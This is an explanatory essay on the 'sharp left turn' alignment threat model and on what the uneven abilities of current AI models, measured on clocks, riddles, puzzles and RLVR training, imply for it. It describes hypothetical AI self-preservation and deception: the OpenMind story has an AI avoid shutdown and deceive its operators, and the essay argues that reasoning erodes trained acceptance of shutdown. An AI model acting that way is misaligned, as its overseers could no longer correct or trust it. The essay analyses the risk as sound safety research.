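# What the uneven abilities of AI models imply for the sharp left turn

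## What does the sharp-left-turn claim predict?

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in AI development when an AI's abilities generalize far beyond its training, across many fields, but its alignment does not. The name comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, who set out the idea in mid-2022 in the essay *A central AI alignment problem*. The essay builds on *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of dangers that MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published shortly before. Soares and Yudkowsky both expect the outcome to be catastrophic for humanity unless someone first works out how to keep such a system pursuing the goals its makers intend.

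The AI models released since then have uneven abilities. They can do mathematics that few professionals can do, but they fail at chores that most people manage without thinking. The prediction is about abilities that spread from field to field, so it matters how far these models' abilities have spread.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, developers show it examples or set it tasks and score the results, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The *training distribution* is the range of situations and tasks those examples come from. *Generalization* means performing well on cases unlike the ones in training. A model that has practiced adding three-digit numbers generalizes a little if it can add four-digit ones, and a great deal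 if it can then keep a company's books. *Transfer* is improvement in one domain caused by training in another, as when extra practice at programming makes a model better at contract law. *Alignment* means pursuing the aims and respecting the limits that the developers intend. It is separate from ability, since a very able system can work toward the wrong ends.

### The argument

Yudkowsky starts by noting that some feats are too expensive or dangerous to practice. Nobody can let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so an AI that succeeds will have to transfer its skill from cheaper, safer training. Soares guesses that a team will at some point get a system that transfers skills well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the degree that it more or less single-handedly threatens the world. He thinks it probably won't have been explicitly trained for its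 most skilled feats. The precedent is humans, who reached the Moon though nobody bred them for rocketry. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares with the essay, draws on this precedent in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), where he defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for it.

Soares argues that skill carries over so far because very different tasks teach the same lessons. Playing strategy games and debugging programs involve different facts, but a system does better at both if it keeps an accurate picture of the situation and drops guesses that the evidence contradicts. Soares compares these lessons to arithmetic, where the same few simple laws apply to apples and to anything else one counts. Yudkowsky makes a parallel claim that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work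 at all, and therefore why general intelligence exists rather than only a collection of special-purpose tricks. If so, training does not have to aim at the core, because many routes lead there and a system that gets near it tends to go the rest of the way. Soares calls this an attractor well. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom.

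Goals behave differently. The argument for this rests on a passage in which Yudkowsky contrasts goals with beliefs. When a system has a false belief, "reality hits back": the system predicts wrongly, its score drops, and gradient descent corrects the error. Gradient descent also corrects a bad method of forming beliefs, because the method keeps producing bad predictions. There is roughly one right answer to how the world works, and correcting any error moves the system toward it.

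No comparable pressure acts on goals. Suppose developers want an AI to pursue a goal U, but it accidentally learns to pursue V, which leads to exactly the same actions as U in every training situation. An AI with either goal would get the same score. Gradient descent works on differences in score, so it would not correct the AI's goal, even though pursuing V may lead to monstrous actions in situations outside training. Thinking well is useful for any goal, and Soares describes the attractor well as having a free parameter, namely what the AI is optimizing for.

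The scores are also less trustworthy for alignment than for prediction. A prediction can be checked against what happens, but human raters usually have to judge whether an action was aligned. Yudkowsky points out that raters make regular, predictable mistakes and can be deceived, so an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings also learns their mistakes.

Training scores also can't distinguish between two theories that agree on all the training data but disagree outside it. However, false beliefs that survive training get corrected later, while wrong goals don't. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, explains this difference with three ingredients found in both evolution and science: generating new variants, selecting the ones that work, and building further variants on top of those. An AI with all three can use them in any orderly environment,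 because it can keep testing which ideas work there. Byrnes's example is the scientific method, which works as well in twenty-first-century biotechnology as it did in seventeenth-century physics. But when an AI pursues V and succeeds, its success gives it no evidence against V.

*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares's follow-up of July 2022, addresses a harder objection, which Soares credits to Vivek Hebbar while warning that the paraphrase may be poor. The objection is that every correction in training carries some information about what the developers want, as well as about how to get it, so developers with the right scoring rule could simply train until the system was both able and aligned. Soares answers that this works only while the gains in ability come from training. Much of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than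 genes, and Soares expects an AI likewise to make many of its gains outside training, by gathering knowledge and methods that help it gather more, while no developer scores each step. On this account, those gains make the AI more skilled without making it more aligned. This answers Hebbar's objection, but the argument now depends largely on a guess about where future gains will come from.

The sharp left turn may also happen during training. A reader's review of Soares's essay, *Sharp Left Turn*, suggests that a network may start as a loose bundle of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goal. Gradient descent then favors a more coherent planner because it scores better. But the planner stores its goal in a different way, and any goal that yields high scores will do, so nothing ensures that it keeps the bundle's goal. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem, and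 the account is an intuition about training with no experiment to support it.

So far the argument is only that nothing pulls an AI's goals in the right direction. Soares also thinks that rising ability will damage alignment that seemed to be in place. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so when a system becomes good at working out what is useful, its reasoning will conflict with whatever training taught it about accepting shutdown. Yudkowsky illustrates this conflict with a system that has learned the general rule for addition from doing sums, and is then trained to hold, as a special exception, that 222 plus 222 makes 555. The system may comply on the training examples, but on new problems far from them it will very probably follow the general rule.

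Human evolution is the only real case that either writer can point to. Natural selection favored apes that passed on more copies of their genes, directly or through relatives, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It produced animals that eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. Humans became able to reason about their genes, which no earlier ape could do, but they kept acting on the old appetites and invented contraception. Yudkowsky adds that human behavior broke from genetic fitness when contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst, and many things that had been true in the ancestral environment stopped being true at the same time. This happened later than farming, which began some 40,000 years into what he treats as a 50,000-year rise. How much anyone can infer from this single case is disputed, and Byrnes, for one, thinks evolution is not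 a great analogy for AI training.

Soares's claim is about intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous, the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Readers have often taken the turn to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. Soares says that this is one way to take a sharp left turn, but that the claim does not depend on it. Humans easily outstrip the other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains well enough to redesign them.

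### Three claims in one

Someone could accept half of this and reject the rest. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, therefore took the prediction apart. Their main claims are that abilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques which used to work will fail during the transition, and that people will not manage to intervene. To the first they attach two optional additions: that abilities in different domains generalize at the same time, and that they do so in a discrete jump. For comparing the prediction with the record of actual models, a slightly different cut is handier:

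1. An AI's abilities generalize far beyond its training distribution and across many fields.
2. They do so suddenly.
3. Its alignment does not follow.

The failure to intervene doesn't need its own number here because it depends so heavily on the other parts. Krakovna and colleagues think it could happen either because the change is too fast for people to notice or because people notice but cannot make progress on alignment in time.

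According to part 1, an AI before the turn is good at what its developers trained it to do and at similar tasks, and after the turn it is good in fields where it had no practice. Krakovna and colleagues require the system to do well in new domains that training did not target, with no tuning for the domain, so a model that becomes superb at chemistry after a year of chemistry exercises does not qualify. Part 1 does not require perfection or skill at everything. Soares remarks that a system need not come close to ideal reasoning to do impressive things, since humans are far from ideal reasoners. The relevant fields are those that let a system reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not.

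Part 2 is that progress will continue as it has so far and then accelerate sharply. Soares's evidence is again the human case. If you plot the best airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity that any animal has achieved, the curve bends sharply when humans start building machines. Soares does not estimate how many months or years the AI version would take, and does not argue for suddenness at length. Soares lists the usual replies (natural selection was not a clever optimizer, humans may not have been so far above the trend, culture may have been a one-time invention) but declines to pursue them, which leaves suddenness the least defended of the three parts.

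Krakovna and colleagues suggest that many skills might improve steadily but be of little use until a model gains one missing skill. The others would then become useful at once, so gradual progress would produce a sudden jump in ability. Their candidates for the missing skill include situational awareness, meaning a model's understanding of what it is and of how its training and deployment work. The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* attributes the belief in a sharp discontinuity to Yudkowsky, Soares and their fellow researcher John Wentworth, and notes that Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, and the staff of the major AI labs do not share it. In the discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, one defender of the belief also expects no warning signs, because a weak general intelligence would outwardly behave just like a very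 capable predecessor.

Suddenness is also the easiest part of the claim to drop. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss these questions, defines the sharp left turn in one sentence that mentions broad generalization and the failure of alignment but not speed. Under that definition, the turn could take years. It might still end badly, but people would have more time to notice it.

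Soares illustrates what part 3 predicts with a story about a fictional lab called OpenMind. The lab trains its AI in many games and simulated worlds. It also trains the AI to let designated characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that stopped the AI from persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because it taught the AI to think accurately. But the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, and the AI begins to avoid being switched off and to deceive its operators when deception is useful.

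Part 3 predicts good and improving results on alignment tests before the turn, and failure after it. This is hard to check before the turn, because the results would look just as good if alignment were easy. Soares concedes this, but names a few observations that could still change the forecast.

### Why uneven models look like a problem

The uneven abilities of current models are usually described as *jagged*. A jagged model has strengths and weaknesses that differ markedly from a person's. It shows expert skill at some tasks but fails at others that people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by Google researchers, describes the concept as inherently anthropocentric, because a model looks jagged to the extent that its pattern of abilities differs from ours.

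The same model can do very well at mathematics and fail at a physical task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A joint research team then had the model control physical robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model tried to insert a plug eleven times, on three robot platforms, and never succeeded.

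That zero is partly due to the hardware. On one of the robot arms, two of the three attempts ended in a collision fault from which the model had no way to recover. The model also had no demonstrations of the task, though most adults would need none. It did pick up and place rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. The contrast still remains, because very few people can solve the mathematics problems and nearly everyone can plug in a lamp.

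Uneven abilities are a clear problem for part 1. If many tasks teach the same few lessons about thinking well, a model that has learned them thoroughly enough to do research mathematics should show them in other tasks too. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that this does not hold for AI, which can do excellently on one problem and fail surprisingly on a similar one. The article quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in the fall of 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people." Sutskever was speaking about weaker models than today's, but the plug and socket example is from October 2026.

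One explanation for the uneven abilities leaves little room for an attractor. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* uses two terms from psychology to suggest that large language models may have a great deal of crystallized intelligence, a stock of learned knowledge and skills, and only slowly gain fluid intelligence, the capacity to work out something unfamiliar. Their abilities would then grow mainly where there is relevant training data. As general-purpose data ran short, companies would have to choose which specialized data to collect or make, and the models would become strongest in the areas the companies prioritized. The essay raises this as a possibility and grants that the models show general reasoning as well as jaggedness. Still, in *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, believers in general intelligence said that in a world without it, animals' mental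 abilities would vary much more and humans would generalize worse. An AI that excels at research mathematics but cannot insert a plug would fit into that world rather well.

Part 2 has a related problem. A sudden turn across many fields requires AI to improve in all of them at about the same time. If AI improves in each field when developers train for it, the advances come at different times, with mathematics in one year and dexterity in a later one. Any single advance may be abrupt and may shock people in that field, but an AI does not master everything that matters all at once, and alignment researchers can observe each advance before the next.

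## How uneven are the models, and how is unevenness measured?

The word *jagged* entered the discussion of AI through an experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 people at Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first worked without AI, the second had GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest model at the time), and the third had GPT-4 plus advice on how to instruct it.

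Some of the consultants worked through 18 short tasks about launching a new shoe, from finding an underserved market to writing the advertising. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their answers more than 40% higher. The other consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with managers, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they read the interviews closely. About 84% of the consultants without AI gave the right answer, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

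Both assignments are ordinary consulting work, and it isn't obvious which one GPT-4 will do badly. The researchers therefore described the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, which doesn't follow a person's sense of what is hard. The experiment shows that GPT-4 had such a frontier, but not how much consulting work lay on either side, because the researchers designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The scores are also for people using AI, so some of the poor performance may come from consultants who trusted a fluent answer.

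The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later popularized the phrase "jagged intelligence." In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) uses a small mathematical model to explain why an average score can hide weak spots. Gans treats all possible tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side. For a task at distance *a* from one known point and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, and the error in the middle grows with the length of the gap.

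Long gaps also contain more tasks, so users land in them more often. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 meters (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If the known points lie at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

Suppose the builders double the number of pylons, so the spans shrink to 1 and 4 meters. The difference between them has halved, but the long span is still four times the short one. Gans uses the ratio and concludes that scaling up an AI makes it more reliable without changing the shape of its unevenness. This conclusion depends on new knowledge being spread evenly along the line, whereas real developers choose where to add data. Even so, anyone who measures jaggedness has to choose between differences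 and ratios, and that choice can affect whether a model seems to be getting smoother.

### The jaggedness index

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use differences to measure unevenness. Their *jaggedness index*, from *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, takes three steps to compute.

1. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person.
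2. Clip the extremes. Choose a limit *C*, such as 3, and replace any *z* above *C* with *C* and any *z* below −*C* with −*C*.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all *N* tasks: *J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²], where *z̄* is their average.

*J* ranges from 0, when the model's score relative to people is the same on every task, to *C*, when half of its scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower limit.

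The worked example compares two of Google's own models on two tests. AIME is a 15-question American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. ARC-AGI-1 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, raw score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
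| AIME 2025, *z* | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, raw score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, *z* | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* scores. That distance is about 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives a *J* of 1.50, and about 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a *J* of 0.91. The newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, so it is smoother by this index.

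Morris and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the method. Results on two tasks are weak evidence about a model that people use for thousands, and a different pair could easily have given a different result. Gemini 3 Pro read 28.9% of analog clocks correctly on an undated leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, compared with 90.7% for people. The same model would probably have looked very jagged if clocks had replaced the grid puzzles.

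The tests' maximum scores also push *J* down as models improve. A perfect AIME score is 15, which is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is 1.57 above. A model that got everything right on both would have a *J* of 0.47, however good it was at harder mathematics or puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.20 of the 15 AIME points, so its successor could score only slightly higher. Some of the fall in *J* from 1.50 to 0.91 therefore comes from the limit on scores.

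The human baselines also come from different groups. The AIME average comes from students good enough at mathematics to enter, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from a much more ordinary group. Gemini's lead in mathematics and its jaggedness would both be larger if it were compared with ordinary adults.

Clipping causes a more serious problem. Suppose a model scores 3 standard deviations above people in mathematics and level with them at an everyday task, while its successor scores 10 above in mathematics and 1 above in the everyday task. The gap has grown from 3 to 9. Without clipping, *J* triples from 1.5 to 4.5. With scores clipped at 3, the mathematics score is 3 for both models, so *J* falls from 1.5 to 1.0 even though the successor is more uneven.

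Morris and colleagues clip scores because an unclipped score can be infinite if people can't do a task at all. They suggest tying the limit to something meaningful, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance. But about one person in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above average, and the best models now solve mathematical problems that no person had been able to solve. Once a model's mathematics score reaches the limit, only its weaker abilities can change *J*, which falls as they catch up. The paper also mentions using medians instead of averages, but that would largely ignore a single very high score.

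A low *J* is easy to misread, even when calculated correctly. A model that is equally bad at everything has a *J* of zero. The baseline includes people's own unevenness, so "smooth" means only that a model's relative strengths and weaknesses match those of humans. The sharp left turn requires great skill in the fields that matter for reshaping the world, not a human-like mix of abilities. Morris and colleagues want people to track a model's floor, the general level below which its abilities don't drop, alongside the index.

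*J* also doesn't show why scores changed. It could fall by the same amount whether developers trained the model on each weakness separately or abilities transferred from other domains, but only transfer would support the claim that abilities generalize far beyond training.

### Scoring ten abilities separately

Publishing the whole profile avoids some of these problems, since readers can see which scores are changing. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models out of ten on each of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities.

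GPT-4 scored 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It scored 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where GPT-4 scored zero. But both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they did not keep learning from experience as a person does.

The standard deviation of these ten scores is 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5. The newer model was much more able and also slightly more uneven, while the index shows unevenness changing in the opposite direction between the two Geminis. The results don't conflict, since they concern different models and abilities, but they show that "smoother" or "more jagged" means little without the list of tasks.

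This scale has an even lower ceiling than the index. It gives no credit for going beyond a well-educated adult, so a model that proves famous conjectures would get the same ten for mathematics as GPT-5. Future models can only raise the low scores, and if they raise them all to the maximum, the profile will be flat by definition. That suits a checklist for AGI, but it can't show whether the gap between a model's strengths and weaknesses is growing.

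The choice of categories also affects the measurement. A list of cognitive abilities has only ten or twenty entries, but Morris and colleagues warn that success on a cognitive test may not carry over to practical work. Lists of practical skills are closer to what users care about but can be unmanageably long. One European catalog has about 14,000 entries. The results also depend on whether testers score the model alone or with its tools. GPT-5 has no lasting memory, but software can save notes and feed them back to it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is.

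### Clocks

The best-documented simple failure is reading an analog clock. Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of this ability, in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, Safar drew 180 clocks from scratch, so that models could not have seen them in training, and tested 11 models and five people. The people read 89.1% correctly and the best model 13.3%. The clocks are harder to read than an ordinary wall clock because their numerals and orientation vary, and some show impossible times that the reader has to reject. But the models' mistakes were also much larger than the people's. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, gives the typical human error as three minutes and the best model's as an hour.

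By March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4 High, could read about half of the clocks, while people could read about 90%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the model's score as 50.1% in one place and 50.6% in another. In September 2026 Illingworth reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had read 120 of the 180 clocks (66.7%). The gap between people and the best model had shrunk from 76 points to 24 in a year.

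The scores of other models make it doubtful that this is a sign of general ability spreading to a neglected task. In the March 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 read only 16 of the clocks (8.9%). It was then at the top of the Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's best-placed model was small, 1,503 points to 1,481, yet OpenAI's model read 91 clocks. If clock reading improved with general ability, models of such similar standing should read clocks about equally well.

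Versions of the same model differ almost as much. On ClockBench's older leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length before answering, scored 11.1%. Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version. In both cases the version that reasoned longer scored worse, although longer reasoning helps models greatly in mathematics.

Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because someone made clock reading a benchmark. Clock faces have right answers, and developers can generate as many labeled examples as they like. This explanation is plausible, but Illingworth has no direct evidence of what the labs trained on. An experiment described by Stanford HAI suggests that such training may not generalize well. After researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, the models did better on familiar styles but still failed on real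 photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed.

Reading cleanly drawn clocks may be close to a solved problem for AI models. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), a paper about making AI draw clocks correctly, uses GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the generated clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) also used two AI readers, to check 1,799 generated images, each meant to show three clocks. The readers agreed on at least 96% of the dials. They could have made the same mistakes, but they would not have agreed so much if they often misread clocks in different ways.

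Cazzaniga asked image models to draw clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models in the study got all three right in only 34% of images. Describing the position of the hands in words didn't help, but giving the model a drawn dial to copy raised the figure to 75%. When the request mentioned no time, 67% of the images across all the models tested had every clock at 10:10, the time watches almost always show in advertisements. This is an unusually clear case of models reproducing their training distribution, although these are image generators and not the language models that do mathematics.

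Other visual tests from 2026 show the same unevenness. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked chatbots which way the symbols on an eye chart were pointing. In their fast modes, GPT was right 97.0% of the time, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. With more time to reason, Grok rose to 96.6% while GPT fell to 93.3%. The wording of the request mattered even more. Through its API, Claude scored 98.6% with full instructions and 50.1% with a shorter version. The jaggedness index requires a single score for each task, but Claude has at least two very different scores on this one.

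*DynaPix* (2026) includes questions that ask which of four images shows how a scene will look after a given time. People chose correctly on 83.3% of these questions and the best model on 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On questions that asked about an event instead of an elapsed time, people did no better than the models. People did best on the time questions and worst on the event questions, while the models did the opposite. Only three people took part, answering 59 questions of all types between them, so the exact human figures are uncertain, but the difference on the time questions is large.

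### Altered word problems and riddles

The clock failures might be due to poor image perception. Failures on text are stronger evidence against a general reasoning core, because language models handle text best.

A well-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In a problem quoted by The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. The paper reported that such details lowered the models' accuracy by 17.5 to 65.7 percentage points. An early reasoning model, o1-preview, had the smallest drop, so even then irrelevant details affected the stronger systems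 less.

Models fail in a similar way on altered riddles. In one familiar riddle, a boy's father has just died, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "he's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version explicitly identifies the surgeon as the boy's father, but several leading models of 2024 still answered that the surgeon was the mother. The original appeared so often in their training data that they gave its answer even though the riddle had changed.

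A single riddle is an anecdote, but researchers have run a larger test of the same weakness with planning puzzles. These are tasks such as stacking blocks in a given order or moving packages between places, written out with explicit rules. The researchers posed 360 of them, 45 in each of eight types, first in ordinary wording and then in a scrambled version that disguised the structure. Stanford HAI gives the results by type, and they add up as follows:

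| | Solved, ordinary wording | Solved, disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (conventional planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |

LAMA searches through the possible moves, so the wording makes no difference to it. GPT-5 matched it on the ordinary puzzles but lost a quarter of its successes without the familiar words. DeepSeek R1 lost two-fifths, and solved only 3 of the 45 block-stacking puzzles. Some of both models' skill evidently came from the wording rather than the logic of the problem. Yet GPT-5 solved 152 disguised puzzles, which it could hardly have done by recalling familiar plans. The result is evidence against both a purely general skill and mere memorization.

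These text failures were found in models from 2024 and 2025, and there are good reasons to think that the worst of them have faded. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and OpenAI reports that it scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. It would be surprising if it still failed the kiwi question. But this infers one skill from a related one, which is risky when models' abilities are uneven. A direct test would be to give the newest models freshly altered problems, since the kiwi question and the surgeon riddle are now famous enough to be in the training data.

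At least one related weakness remained in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted, a problem Mowshowitz had thought was in the past. This is a reviewer's judgment, and it would be hard to turn into a test score because the jaggedness index would need a human average and standard deviation for understanding what somebody meant.

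## Why are models strong in some domains and weak in others?

Developers train models much more heavily in some domains than in others, but this produces uneven abilities only when transfer between domains is limited. If everything a model learned from mathematics carried over to law and medicine, training it on mathematics alone would make it good at all three. The sharp left turn is a claim about abilities spreading to fields the model wasn't trained in, so the amount of transfer bears on it more directly than the unevenness does. Researchers can measure transfer by training a model in one domain and testing it in others.

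### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it to answer questions helpfully. In 2025 the labs added another major stage, *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), according to a year-end review by Karpathy that Willison (2025) quotes. It works as follows:

1. The developers give the model a problem with a known answer, and the model writes several attempts, including its reasoning. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
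2. A program checks each attempt and scores it 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Gradient descent makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The process repeats over thousands of problems.

A common version of step 3 compares each score *r* with the other scores on the same problem. The strength of the push is *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. Training strengthens whatever habits led to right answers. Karpathy notes that these come to include splitting a problem into intermediate steps and going back to try another approach.

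RLVR needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time, because if all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) excluded problems that a weak model solved at least 15 times in 16. It also excluded problems that a strong model never solved, since many of these had faulty answers or were unsuitable for training.

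RLVR favors mathematics and code because answers in those domains are easy to check automatically. A program can compare a number with the reference answer, or run the model's code on tests, millions of times without human review. Cheng and colleagues found that most published work on RLVR used only those two domains. When they built training sets for six domains, they kept about 54,000 of 162,000 mathematics problems but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. Science answers can be worded in many ways, so they had to use a small language model as the checker. They filtered the science questions more strictly because its judgments were less reliable.

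Code is harder to check than mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that a buggy program can pass limited tests, while a good one can fail because of a formatting problem. Models' abilities also vary within mathematics. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad solved the geometry by something close to brute force but struggled with the two combinatorics problems. He thinks they would have won gold if the exam had contained more geometry.

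### Context, adversaries, physical work and the choice of data

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, discusses several causes of unevenness, the first being that some tasks are hard to check. One example is business strategy, where the results may take years to arrive. Another is planning a child's summer from a list of camps with different dates, reviews and friends attending. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it's hard to write a program that scores the result.

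Toner adds three causes that have less to do with training. The first is whether the relevant information fits into a prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A programmer can paste in a small codebase, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to use several clumsy university websites, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception. The second is whether the model faces adversaries. A scientist who asks a model for help isn't trying to trick it, but a model that reads the open web may find text planted to hijack it, and a military system has an enemy who wants it to fail. The third is whether the task requires physical work. A robot can mix powders and measure the resulting material, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts by hand, finds out why they don't fit, and builds others.

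Some of these causes don't count against a model's general intelligence. A brilliant new employee would also be bad at Georgetown's grant websites in the first week, because they would lack information. After a month of asking colleagues, they would probably manage, and it is fair to criticize a model that could not do the same. Toner expects progress on many of these problems and grants that AI may eventually beat people at most things, but claims that different abilities will arrive at different times.

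Labs also decide what goes into the training data. GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and in a 2026 talk Karpathy attributed most of the improvement to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data, according to a listener's notes. The story is secondhand and concerns one game, but Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, and it shows how easily an outsider could mistake a choice of data for general progress from building a bigger model. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes another example from the talk, in which a model that could rework a 100,000-line program advised Karpathy to walk to a nearby car wash, which would have left his car at home. A lab could presumably fix this by training on such questions, but there are a great many of them and nobody has a complete list.

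### An outside checker and a sense of what makes sense

RLVR depends on someone having built a checker, but people often make progress without one. Byrnes explains how by dividing selection, one of his three ingredients of progress alongside generation and accumulation, into two kinds. One uses new evidence from outside, such as an experiment or a program that checks proofs. The other uses what he calls discernment, a person's sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know.

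AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had all three ingredients in chess. It generated moves, its built-in simulator determined who won, and it kept the improvements in its network, so it could get better for as long as it ran, with no new data from people. A model trained with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, can do the same in mathematics. But human mathematicians developed the subject without Lean. Byrnes argues that a group of them locked in a building with pens and paper for a month would come out knowing more mathematics. Their discernment also improves with practice, even though nobody marks their work.

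This matters because no perfect checker exists for military strategy, macroeconomics or running a business. Byrnes considers the objection that people have made little progress in those fields, which would suggest that human discernment isn't much use without a checker. He thinks the objection is partly true but greatly overstated. Some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of experimentation because they are better at judging which experiments to do and what the results mean.

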